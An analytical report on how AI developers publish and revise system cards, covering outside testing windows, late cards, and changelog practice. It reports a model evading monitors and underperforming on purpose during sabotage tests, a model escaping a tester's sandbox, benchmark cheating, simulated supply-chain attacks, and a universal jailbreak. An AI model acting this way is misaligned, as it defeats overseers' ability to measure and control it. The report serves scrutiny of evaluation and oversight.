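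Compressing a long document into a trading card also removes some of the conditions behind a score. The Astra entry shows 99.9 for ARC-AGI-3 but omits that this result came from the harness with OpenAI's own features, not the standard one. The entry does include the useful qualification that Astra leaves substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes.

A card's length is a poor guide to how easily a reader can find the main result. OpenAI makes an unwelcome finding fairly easy to find in the Astra card by including it among the seven points of the overview. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors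 while carrying out sabotage tasks. Most of the other points report improvements, so someone who skimmed the headings could easily notice only the good news.

In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the model exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox and read files beyond its test environment. The company rated the incident low in severity. The incident appears in the executive summary and in the alignment chapter (page 96), under reports from pilot use, but not in the chapter on agentic safety, which ends seven pages earlier.

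## When the card is written and what it cannot yet contain

Developers usually write the card while evaluations are still running and the product is still changing. If the card comes out on the day of release, it may include some results from an earlier checkpoint, from safeguards that have since changed, or from unfinished tests.

### From training to publication

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic dated several of the steps. According to the card, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before giving staff wide access to an early version. It wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

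A day is long enough to run automated tests and read some transcripts, but not to see how an agent behaves over weeks of real work. Anthropic reports that it found problems in its safety processes only after it started using the model internally.

While staff used early versions of the model, Anthropic collected their reports, monitored the model's activity and ran its own tests. Some of the problematic actions in the card's alignment chapter come from these early versions. They show what the training process can produce, but not how often the final model would do the same thing, because later training may have made the behaviour rarer or only harder to notice.

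Outside testers also worked on early versions. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR evaluated one of them during a limited period in March 2026 and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, later compared an early internal checkpoint with the version Anthropic's partners received in April and found the April version much stronger at cyber tasks. If METR's version was similar to that early checkpoint, its estimate probably understates what the partners' version could do.

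Next, the developer chooses a final checkpoint and safeguards, and managers decide whether and to whom to release the model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners and published the card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The card included findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's possible welfare. On 8 April, Anthropic corrected its account of those findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It had apparently summarised an older draft.

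Safeguards can also change while staff are writing about them. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and noted two days later that the original text had described an initial version of its safeguards on using the models to develop other language models.

### How much outsiders can do before release

METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for 10 business days, half the minimum that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR used five tasks to evaluate whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and called its evaluation preliminary. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment.

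Reviewing the transcripts of an agentic evaluation can take much longer than running it. Suppose a team runs five long tasks ten times each, and a reviewer needs three hours to check each transcript for cheating or broken tools. The 50 transcripts would take 150 hours, or almost four weeks for one person. The runs could finish in a day or two in parallel, but two reviewers would still need most of a ten-day window to check them. Then the testers have to write up their findings. Anthropic also had a chance to review and edit METR's summary before it appeared in the card.

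Some outside findings are published too late to be included in the card at release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### The late and missing cards of 2025

In 2025 the more basic complaint was that some products had no card at all when people started using them.

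| Product | First access | Card | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | OpenAI wrote in the card that it had tested the product before launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Google called the first release experimental and planned a card for general availability |
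| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | OpenAI said that the model was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

OpenAI and xAI defended their testing, but critics were also complaining about publication. Deep research reads web pages written by strangers, so prompt injection is an obvious risk. Even if OpenAI had tested for it thoroughly, paying customers had to wait 23 days to read the results. Google's explanation was weaker because an experimental label doesn't protect people who are already using the model. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 was more reasonable because a less capable model may add little catastrophic risk. But a company building an agent on it would still want to know how it handles malicious instructions.

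Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page OpenAI launched in May 2025 in response to the criticism. OpenAI said that system cards give safety results at launch, and that the hub would let it keep publishing them afterward. The hub covered harmful content, jailbreaks, false statements and how a model ranks instructions from different sources. The last category is relevant to prompt injection, but none of the four measures how an agent behaves during a long task.

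Developers have since begun publishing cards sooner, at least for major models. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card on release day, and OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6 while the model was still in a limited preview. California's deadline now also depends on when third parties can use a model, whether or not the developer calls it experimental. The harder problem in 2026 has been that a card published on time can still lack the result readers most need.

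### GPT-5.5 and the unverified safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, relying on safeguards to stop ordinary users from exploiting the model's hacking skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's experts also needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for many different requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn requests in which the model acted as an agent.

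OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI tried to verify how well the final version worked, but a configuration problem prevented it from doing so. OpenAI said it had addressed the jailbreak and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

AISI's finding and OpenAI's statement can both be true. Blocking every known jailbreak shows that the fixes work against those attacks, but testers have to attack the final version from scratch to find out whether skilled attackers can devise a new one. AISI was well placed to do this, since its experts had already jailbroken an earlier version in six hours. After the updates, they might have needed about as long or far longer.

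The Decoder reports that the configuration problem was in the deployed version, while Digital Watch doesn't specify where it was. If the problem was in the product itself, some of the protections that OpenAI had tested may not have been working as intended for customers, but if it affected only the copy that AISI received, customers may have had exactly those protections.

In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that government testing achieves little if testers can't verify the final product and the company doesn't have to listen to them. He acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. But it is hard to dispute his narrower point that OpenAI's case for a public release depended on the safeguards, and that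 AISI had independently verified the model's dangerous skill but not the final safeguards against its misuse.

On 24 April, OpenAI (2026) updated the GPT-5.5 card with more information about safeguards for customers who connect their own software to the model. The card also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model with more computation in parallel. OpenAI treated most safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, and tested Pro separately where it thought the difference might affect the risk. This saves time, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement about when the difference matters.

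### Estimating real use in advance

A card published at release can't report how customers have used the released model. To estimate what GPT-5.5 would do in ordinary use, OpenAI took conversations between users and an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with identifying details removed. It had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, then labeled the results with software. This method gives OpenAI a realistic range of requests without exposing customers to the new model.

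Having the new model rewrite only the last reply is less informative about agents. For example, GPT-5.4 might have asked for permission before deleting a folder at step 12 of a 40-step coding session. If GPT-5.5 would have deleted the folder without asking, rewriting the last reply would not reveal this, because GPT-5.4 had already made all the earlier choices. Testers would have to restart the session at step 12 and let GPT-5.5 continue in a copy of the original computing environment, which costs more and may be impossible if nobody saved the environment.

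Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to estimate how a model will behave in real use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside tests and research into the model's internal workings.

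### The early version of Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced the two 5.2 models on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI, METR and Frontier Design had tested the underlying model before release, but METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the early version's name as "Model 3 Early".

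METR thought the early version was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though METR was uncertain. The released model is weaker, so it probably can't either. METR also found the early version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. This finding is harder to apply to the released model, because part of the improvement might have been unique to the early version.

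The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was weaker than the final version. A weaker checkpoint can show that a model is already dangerous, but its failures don't show that the final version is safe. For tests of propensity, a difference in skill doesn't support this kind of inference. Later training could make an agent more honest about its mistakes or better at hiding them, so testers would need to repeat at least some propensity tests on the final version.

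METR tested Model 3 Early, but in its conclusions as Mowshowitz reproduces them, "Claude Mythos 5.2" appears in square brackets. A reader could easily miss the difference between the two versions of Mythos 5.2. The card would be clearer if it kept the name of the tested version.

Mowshowitz considers it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released model at AI research to keep it below a threshold in its safety policy. He infers this from the difference in skill and offers no direct evidence of intent. Training that improves a model in one respect can unintentionally weaken it in another. The suspicion is part of a wider dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 had reached that threshold, and outsiders can see little of the relevant evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published four days before the release, reports that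 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Outside testers sometimes get the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, access to the model's unedited chain of thought, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding harness. The model's cheating still kept METR from producing a robust time horizon, but METR didn't have to guess how far the tested model differed from the released one.

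### Early access to Mythos Preview

Partners who receive a model before it is announced may use it for weeks before the public can read anything about its risks. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its partner programme for Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, it wrote that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access.

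*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke its own Responsible Scaling Policy by publishing the discussion late. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. The discussion can appear in a system card or elsewhere. Anthropic published it on 7 April, with the announcement.

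In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic cites this requirement and describes the model as significantly more capable than its predecessor. From this, the critic infers that Anthropic regarded the April release as a public deployment, even though ordinary customers couldn't use the model. If a release to selected organisations counts, the critic sees no principled reason to exclude the earlier release to the launch partners. The partners' software also runs on so much of the internet that an agent misbehaving inside those companies could do enormous damage.

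The critic suggests that Anthropic might reply that only the expansion to the 40 additional organisations counted as public, but finds that distinction arbitrary. Anthropic could also argue that neither release was public in the ordinary sense, since it chose every recipient. On that reading, it had no duty under this clause to publish in April but did so anyway. The card doesn't clearly rule this out, because in it Anthropic refers to models it "releases", while the policy refers to models it "publicly" deploys.

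This second defence would avoid a breach but leave a large gap in the policy. A company could give a powerful agent to hundreds of chosen customers without having to publish a discussion under the clause. The critic would close the gap by defining public deployment so that impartial observers would agree on whether a release counts, preferably by including every release outside Anthropic.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a similar discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". This requirement always covers models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so if Anthropic had made the determination immediately, the discussion would have been due in late March. Publishing on 7 April would have complied with the policy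 if Anthropic made the determination on or after 8 March, or if the requirement never covered the model.

The critic considers this part of the case unclear. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". An increase from very low to slightly less low could be significant in relative terms and trivial in absolute terms, and the policy doesn't specify which measure applies. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model the critic consulted, saw a stronger case for a violation, but the critic disagreed with parts of its reasoning. For example, Opus took the length of Anthropic's risk analysis as a sign that the risk had grown, but a company might need a long analysis to establish that it hadn't.

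A more serious weakness of the 30-day rule is that the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one. A developer can therefore delay publication by postponing the determination. The critic would require the determination before internal use begins, since one of the risks is that the model might sabotage the developer's own systems.

The critic doubts that the delay itself mattered much for the risk of extinction and cares more about whether Anthropic can follow a checklist that might one day require it to stop.

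### When a model counts as released

"Release" can refer to several dates, and different people need information at each one. A model with access to a developer's code and computers can cause damage from the first day of internal use, so the developer needs to have tested it for sabotage and destructive behaviour by then. A partner that lets the model scan its software needs to know about prompt injection and unauthorised actions before it grants access. The safeguards on the finished product matter more to the general public.

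A single card published at general release comes too late for the staff and partners who use the model earlier. The developer can brief partners privately, and often has good reasons to keep an unfinished model secret, but the partners' customers get no warning. If a bank's agent leaks customers' account details in March, a card published in April is of little use to those customers.

One solution is to publish both a preview card and a full card, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. In the preview card, OpenAI stated that its safeguard testing would continue during the preview. It had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In the full card, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, though none reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity. Publishing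 two cards gives early users some information on time and later users a more complete account, but readers have to compare two long documents to find out what changed.

### Publishing on time or waiting

Publishing provisional results has drawbacks. Journalists and customers read a card most closely in its first days, and many will never see a correction. Once the model is on sale, the developer also has less reason to finish a test that might embarrass it. Even with a careful outside review, the public text can stay outdated for a while. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was dated 11 February 2026, and METR received a revised version on 3 March. When METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, it was still expecting Anthropic to update the public version.

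Releasing a model without its card is usually worse than releasing it with a provisional one. Grok 4 was available for six weeks before xAI published its card, so users had to make decisions without any of the evaluation results. A provisional card would have helped them, provided that xAI had marked the unfinished parts.

The developer can also delay the release, which makes sense if a missing result could change the decision to release. OpenAI relied on its safeguards to make GPT-5.5 safe for the public, so it had a strong reason to fix the configuration problem and let AISI attack the final version before release. A missing score on an office-work benchmark would not justify the same delay. To keep a slow outside tester from holding up a product indefinitely, OpenAI could set a limit in advance, such as ten business days from the date the tester receives a working copy, and publish the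 reason if the test was still unfinished.

Waiting for every possible result would make little sense, because some problems appear only after thousands of people have used an agent. Delay also hurts people who would benefit from the model, including the defenders who used Mythos Preview to find security flaws. If the missing results aren't essential to the release decision, the developer can publish the card on time, identify the version it tested, list the unfinished checks and give a date for completing them.

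## How cards are revised after release

A developer that finishes a test, finds a mistake or changes the model's safeguards after release has to inform people who have already read the card. Developers revise cards in at least six ways, some of which erase the earlier text.

### Six forms of revision

Suppose a card reports 41 successes in 100 runs of a hacking test. Three weeks after release, the developer discovers that the scorer counted as successes ten runs in which the model copied the answer from an exposed file, so the correct figure is 31. The table shows what readers could learn under each form of revision.

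| Form | What the developer does | What a later reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | Corrects the card and adds a dated entry at the front | The old figure, if the entry quotes it |
| Replaced file | Swaps the PDF for a corrected one without comment | Nothing, unless someone kept a copy |
| Note on a web page | Corrects the page and adds a dated sentence | The fact that something changed, and perhaps the topic |
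| Addendum | Leaves the card alone and publishes a shorter document | The whole earlier text, which stays online |
| Page of running results | Overwrites 41 with 31 | Only 31, unless the page keeps a history |
| Next model's card | Prints 31 in a column beside the new model's score | Both figures, but probably not the reason for the difference |

Anthropic combines the first two forms. It replaces the PDF each time it adds a changelog entry, so the current file lists the changes but does not include earlier versions of the pages. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a page accompanying a private archive copy, Anthropic's landing page for the card redirects to the published PDF. A link to the landing page in a news article from 10 June may therefore lead to text that the journalist never saw.

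### Small corrections to the Opus 4.6 card

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has the fullest changelog of the company's 2026 cards discussed here, with four entries in the month after publication. On 6 February 2026, Anthropic standardised capitalisation in footnotes, changed "model card" to "system card" on one page, and replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout.

The first two changes don't affect what anyone would conclude about the model, but the third can. It identifies a different edition of a computer-use test, and the same model can score differently on two editions. Anyone who had compared the Opus 4.6 figure with another model's score on the original OSWorld would have to redo the comparison.

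The next three entries correct four scores.

| Date | Test | Old score | New score | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 70.7% | 70.6% | None given |
| 17 February | Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Better detection found 3 more cases of cheating |
| 6 March | BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Better detection found 3 more unintended solutions |
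| 6 March | BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Better detection found 11 unintended solutions, 3 of which the model could not replace with a legitimate one |

None of these corrections exceeds a quarter of a percentage point, and none would change a customer's choice of model. In the March entry, however, Anthropic treated the two BrowseComp results differently. For the single agent, it marked the three suspect answers as wrong without rerunning those problems. For the group of agents, it blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems, and 8 of the new answers were correct.

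Both methods are defensible, but their scores aren't comparable. Each problem is worth about 0.08 points, so if Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score for several agents would have fallen to about 85.9%, and the lead over the single agent would have been about 2.2 points instead of 2.8. The single agent might also have regained some of its three lost answers in a second attempt.

Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. As a result, the highest point on the card's chart of score against computation has gone through the stricter check, but the other points have not. Readers can tell this because Anthropic explained its method in the changelog. The MMMU-Pro entry gives only the two numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cause was a typing error or a fault in the test.

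On 10 February Anthropic also changed the card's description of its commitment to write sabotage risk reports. The first version covered "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The new version has "all future frontier models", which Anthropic says matches the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. Adding "frontier" could exempt a cheaper model that outperforms Opus 4.5 but is less capable than Anthropic's best model. The changelog quotes both versions, which makes it easier to check Anthropic's explanation against the Opus 4.5 card.

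### Corrections to test conditions

A correction can change what a score means without changing the score itself. On 3 June 2026, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in a section on multi-agent harnesses in the Claude Opus 4.8 card. These harnesses are software that lets several copies of a model share a task. The entry recording the change is one line long and includes no score.

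A score measured with no token limit doesn't show what a model can do within one million tokens. If a system solved 60% of its tasks within a million tokens and 75% with no limit, a card that reported 75% as the score under the limit would exaggerate the system's efficiency. The error would matter especially for a group of agents, because every agent uses tokens and the group would reach a shared limit sooner than a single agent would.

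The wrong label could also mislead outside testers. A tester who followed the printed conditions would stop each run at a million tokens, and might get a lower score and suspect Anthropic of inflating its result. How much the correction matters depends on how many runs went past a million tokens, a number the changelog doesn't include. If none did, the two labels describe the same results.

The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has two similar corrections. On 11 June, Anthropic corrected the effort setting it had reported as Fable 5's best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". A customer who had relied on the first version might have paid for extra reasoning that made the model worse at such work. On 25 June, Anthropic withdrew its description of a grading change in another test, BenchCAD, because the published scores came from runs before that change.

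Anthropic gives the wrong section number for the BenchCAD correction, though the error is harmless. It cites section 8.15.4, but the card's table of contents lists BenchCAD under 8.16.4 and the methodology of the multi-agent tests under 8.15.4.

### Evidence about the wrong model

One day after publishing the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. The quotation was in a section of anecdotes and noteworthy behaviours, so it probably had little influence on the decision to restrict the model. But this kind of error is more serious than a rounding mistake, because the evidence comes from a different model. In a study of whether agents delete files without permission, swapping two transcripts could hide the fact that a model does so.

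The changelog doesn't reproduce the deleted quotation. That may be reasonable for an anecdote, but someone who cited a quotation from the earlier version can't tell from the new file whether it was the misattributed one.

Anthropic's correction of the findings from Eleos AI Research, made the same day, leaves out even more. The entry cites Eleos's updated report as the cause but gives neither the old finding nor the new one, so readers can't tell whether Eleos had become more or less worried about the model's welfare. The direction of such a change matters a great deal for an outside group, because it may have spent weeks on a judgement that the developer then summarised in a few lines.

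Anthropic also changed the card that day to rename its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one measure. Anthropic uses this index to track how quickly its models improve. Readers could confuse the card's original name for it with Epoch's public leaderboard. Anyone who checked Anthropic's trend against the public figures would have been comparing two different indexes.

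### New safeguards and new text

Most entries in these changelogs correct a description, but the main entry for Fable 5 on 11 June, two days after release, records a change to the product. Anthropic changed the behavior of Fable 5's safeguard against helping people develop advanced language models, then rewrote the text about it throughout the card.

Willison (2026) quoted the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, published the day before the revision. In that passage, Anthropic described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as requests to design chips or build the systems that train large models. The post's title expresses the objection that users would have no way to know when the safeguard was active.

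In the revised text, Anthropic (2026) explains that classifiers detect the request. In the company's apps, an older Opus model then answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

If Fable 5's original safeguard gave no sign that it was active, an outside tester who measured the model's AI research skill on 10 June could have recorded it as weak without knowing that the safeguard was limiting it. After the revision, the tester would know which answers to exclude. Results from before and after the revision should not go in the same table, and testers can use the dated entry to separate them.

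Anthropic kept the model welfare chapter's discussion of the first safeguard and labelled it as describing the earlier version. But it deleted a footnote on the alignment of models with that safeguard, calling it "no longer relevant". The footnote would still be relevant to anyone investigating how the model behaved during those two days. The changelog does not include the footnote's text.

### A one-word change in a risk rating

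The 25 June entry for the same card also changes a conclusion. Anthropic revised the model's alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the fuller assessment in section 2.4.

A third-party web copy stored on 22 June, before the correction, supports Anthropic's explanation for lowering the risk rating 16 days after release. The summary in that copy rates the risk "low", but the introduction to the risk evaluations already describes it as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The two sections therefore disagreed before the change, and the summary gave the higher rating. Without the older copy, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that it was correcting an inconsistency rather than lowering the rating to suit the product.

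Bike4Mind reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June because of a US government export-control directive, and that Anthropic said it was working to restore it. The changelog doesn't mention this. In the 25 June version, Anthropic corrected a hyperlink but still described Fable 5 as a model "for general use". If access hadn't returned by then, the card was out of date on a basic fact about the release.

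### Stored copies of two cards

People who keep copies of a card can check whether its changelog is complete. Three stored copies of the Opus 4.6 card date from 5 February, 11 February and 8 March 2026. The first has no changelog, and its section on a computer-use test is headed "OSWorld". In the second, the heading is "OSWorld-Verified", the promise about frontier models is narrower, and there is a changelog with entries up to 10 February. The third adds entries for 17 February and 6 March.

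Every difference in wording between the introductions of the first two copies matches a changelog entry. This is good evidence that Anthropic recorded its changes carefully, at least in that part of the card.

The second copy also marks one revision in the text itself, which improves on the changelog. The original text said that Anthropic would publish its sabotage risk report shortly after launch. Anthropic kept that statement and added a dated update in brackets with a link to the report. Readers can see both the plan at release and what Anthropic later did, without comparing files.

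Adding a changelog pushed the rest of the document back by a page, so the promise about sabotage reports is on page 12 of the first copy and page 13 of the second. Anthropic's entry for 6 February uses the new numbering. Anyone who cites a card by page number therefore needs to give the date of the file too.

Two files of the Claude Sonnet 5 card are harder to explain. Both are dated 30 June 2026 on the cover, and neither has a changelog. Their opening pages are identical, but one file has 248,776 characters of text and the other has 248,777.

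The extra character may be a stray space or a comma. But comparing lengths can't show that the change was trivial, because changing a score from 70.7% to 70.6% leaves the length the same. Two people could also cite "the Sonnet 5 card of 30 June" and mean different files. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by putting a version number on the cover of each revision, even when the only change is a comma.

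### Notes and addenda at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes its cards mainly as web pages and marks some changes with a sentence on the page. ConductAtlas (2026) reproduces the one for the GPT-5.5 update of 24 April 2026, which gives only the date and the subject. It doesn't show which paragraphs are new or whether OpenAI removed anything, so a developer who read the card on 23 April would have to reread all of it.

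A revision note is more useful when it appears at the changed section. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, two older reasoning models, OpenAI put a dated note at the start of a section on chain-of-thought evaluations to show that it had added the section after the rest of the card.

Dates on web pages can also be wrong. OpenAI (2024) dates the o3 and o4-mini card 1 March 2024, but describes it in the text as the first card under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which the company published in April 2025. The printed date is more than a year too early, perhaps because of an error when OpenAI moved the card to a new site. Sorting OpenAI's cards by date to study how its testing developed would therefore put this one in the wrong place. The page also has a banner saying that the system is no longer in production, which is useful to anyone who arrives from an old link.

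Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an even shorter note, a "last updated" date near the top. Readers could tell from it that the text could have changed, but not where.

OpenAI often writes an addendum for variants and updated models. Its website *Deployment safety* lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, and another to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October 2026. An addendum saves the developer from repeating tests that still apply and leaves the original card intact as a record of what OpenAI claimed at release.

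Readers may have to follow a chain of documents. A list of OpenAI's cards that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 includes an addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent. The addendum supplements the GPT-5.2 card, which is itself an update to the GPT-5 card. A company that wants the full account of the coding agent may need all three documents, and the later ones may have replaced some statements in the earlier ones.

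The titles of OpenAI's documents don't make their order obvious. OpenAI uses "addendum" both for new models and for updates to existing ones, and "update" both for GPT-5.2 and for a separate October document on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Some variants get their own card. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, which links to the main GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI writes that it keeps monitoring the model after launch and adjusts its safeguards "as appropriate", so they can change after the card is published.

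Revising a parent card can also raise doubts about an addendum that relies on it. If OpenAI corrected a prompt-injection score in the GPT-5.2 card, readers of the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum would need to know whether the corrected score still supported the addendum's conclusions. If the addendum gave the date of the parent version it relied on, readers could at least see that the parent card had changed since then.

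### The Safety Evaluations Hub

In May 2025, OpenAI published its Safety Evaluations Hub, which gave scores for several models in one place. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI promised to update the scores "periodically", which left the timing up to the company.

A continuously updated page is convenient for someone choosing a model today, who needs the current score, but it is less useful for working out what the developer knew at release. Unless the developer keeps dated versions, replacing a jailbreak score of 0.95 with 0.91 removes the evidence behind the original release decision from the page.

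By September 2026, OpenAI's main safety page directed readers to a "deployment safety hub", as captured by ConductAtlas. OpenAI describes the Deployment Safety site as a place to share how its deployed models perform in evaluations, which is close to the purpose of the 2025 hub. But the site's recent entries are cards, addenda and updates for particular models and tools, each with its own page. This format preserves old results better than a single table of current scores, and it has room for agentic tests. However, to follow one measure over time, readers have to open each document and check whether OpenAI changed the test.

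In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI repeats its warning about comparing scores across cards.

### Corrections that arrive with the next model

Developers often leave the old card unchanged and publish a different figure for the old model in the next card. The comparison figures in OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 cards come from the latest versions of older models, as do those in the Astra card.

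The practice makes sense for customers, who can only buy the latest version. But it means that any difference between two cards could have several causes. If an older model scored 0.95 at launch and 0.91 in its successor's card, OpenAI may have changed the model, replaced the grader or fixed a fault in the test, or the difference may be chance. A change to the model would mean that the product had become less safe since its release, while the other causes might have nothing to do with its behaviour. Readers could tell these causes apart if the later card also listed the launch score and briefly explained any large difference.

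The autonomy chapter of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card lists revised scores for earlier models in a subsection called "Previous model scores update". This helps people who read the new card, but someone who opens an older model's card may never learn that Anthropic has revised the scores.

Definitions can also change between cards. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic prints two versions of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons side by side. Under the earlier version, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the later version, the model must be able to substitute for scarce human experts, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

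Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its arguments in past cards would work under either version. The new definition requires more help from the model but less resulting damage, so it isn't simply weaker or stronger. The difference mattered two weeks later, when Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the threshold. That would have been harder to argue under the old wording, "significantly help", although Anthropic could still have pointed to the greater damage that the old definition required.

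The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 cards use the older definition. The conclusion "does not cross the threshold" therefore has slightly different meanings across Anthropic's 2026 cards, and the difference is shown only in the side-by-side table in the Opus 4.8 card.

### What page monitoring catches

Outsiders can monitor the pages automatically to catch changes that developers don't record. ConductAtlas saves a page at intervals and gives each version a fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the content. The fingerprint changes if even one character of the content changes. The service then compares the sentences, summarizes the change and rates its severity.

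For the GPT-5.5 card, this has produced many alerts of little value. In its alert of 30 July 2026, ConductAtlas reported one modified sentence. OpenAI had replaced two of the three articles in the "Keep reading" list, and the text about the model had not changed. ConductAtlas's *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) includes a similar alert for 11 July, when a link to a bug bounty appeared in the list. In September, ConductAtlas (2026) sent an alert on the GPT-5 card for the same reason.

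The summaries also need checking. The one for 30 July states that OpenAI replaced three articles with two others while keeping one of the original three, which can't be right. The reliable part of the alert is the text before and after the change, which is printed below the summary.

A more serious limitation is that ConductAtlas appears to monitor the short page that introduces the GPT-5.5 card rather than the full card. It counts only nine sentences on the page, and the full card is far longer. If OpenAI changed a score in the full card, which is on a separate site, ConductAtlas would probably miss it, even though it had reported every new link in the reading list.

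ConductAtlas's severity ratings also need checking. In September, it noticed that OpenAI had removed several links to system cards from its safety page and added a "Load more" button, and it rated the change as low severity. That rating is fair if the links only moved behind the button, but if some cards became hard to find, the change matters more to a researcher than a rewritten paragraph would.

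Counting changed sentences doesn't separate important changes from trivial ones. Anthropic's change from "low" to "very low" altered one sentence, and so did OpenAI's new reading list. A better monitor would track the full card, ignore menus and lists of links, and send an alert whenever a number, a test condition or a risk rating changed. It would have caught the correction to Opus 4.8's token budget on the day Anthropic made it. A person would still have to judge what each change meant.

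Monitoring is most useful for keeping copies of earlier versions. Willison's post preserved a passage about Fable 5 that Anthropic rewrote a day later, but only because people had found the passage odd. Automatic copies would also preserve passages that seem unremarkable at first but turn out to matter months later.

### A useful revision record

A good record of a correction would include the old value, the new value, the cause, and the effect on the decision to release the model. Anthropic's BrowseComp entry for Opus 4.6 has the first three. The token-budget entry for Opus 4.8 has the old and new conditions but no cause, and the Mythos Preview entry on Eleos has a cause but neither the old nor the new findings. No entry in these four changelogs records whether the correction affected the release decision.

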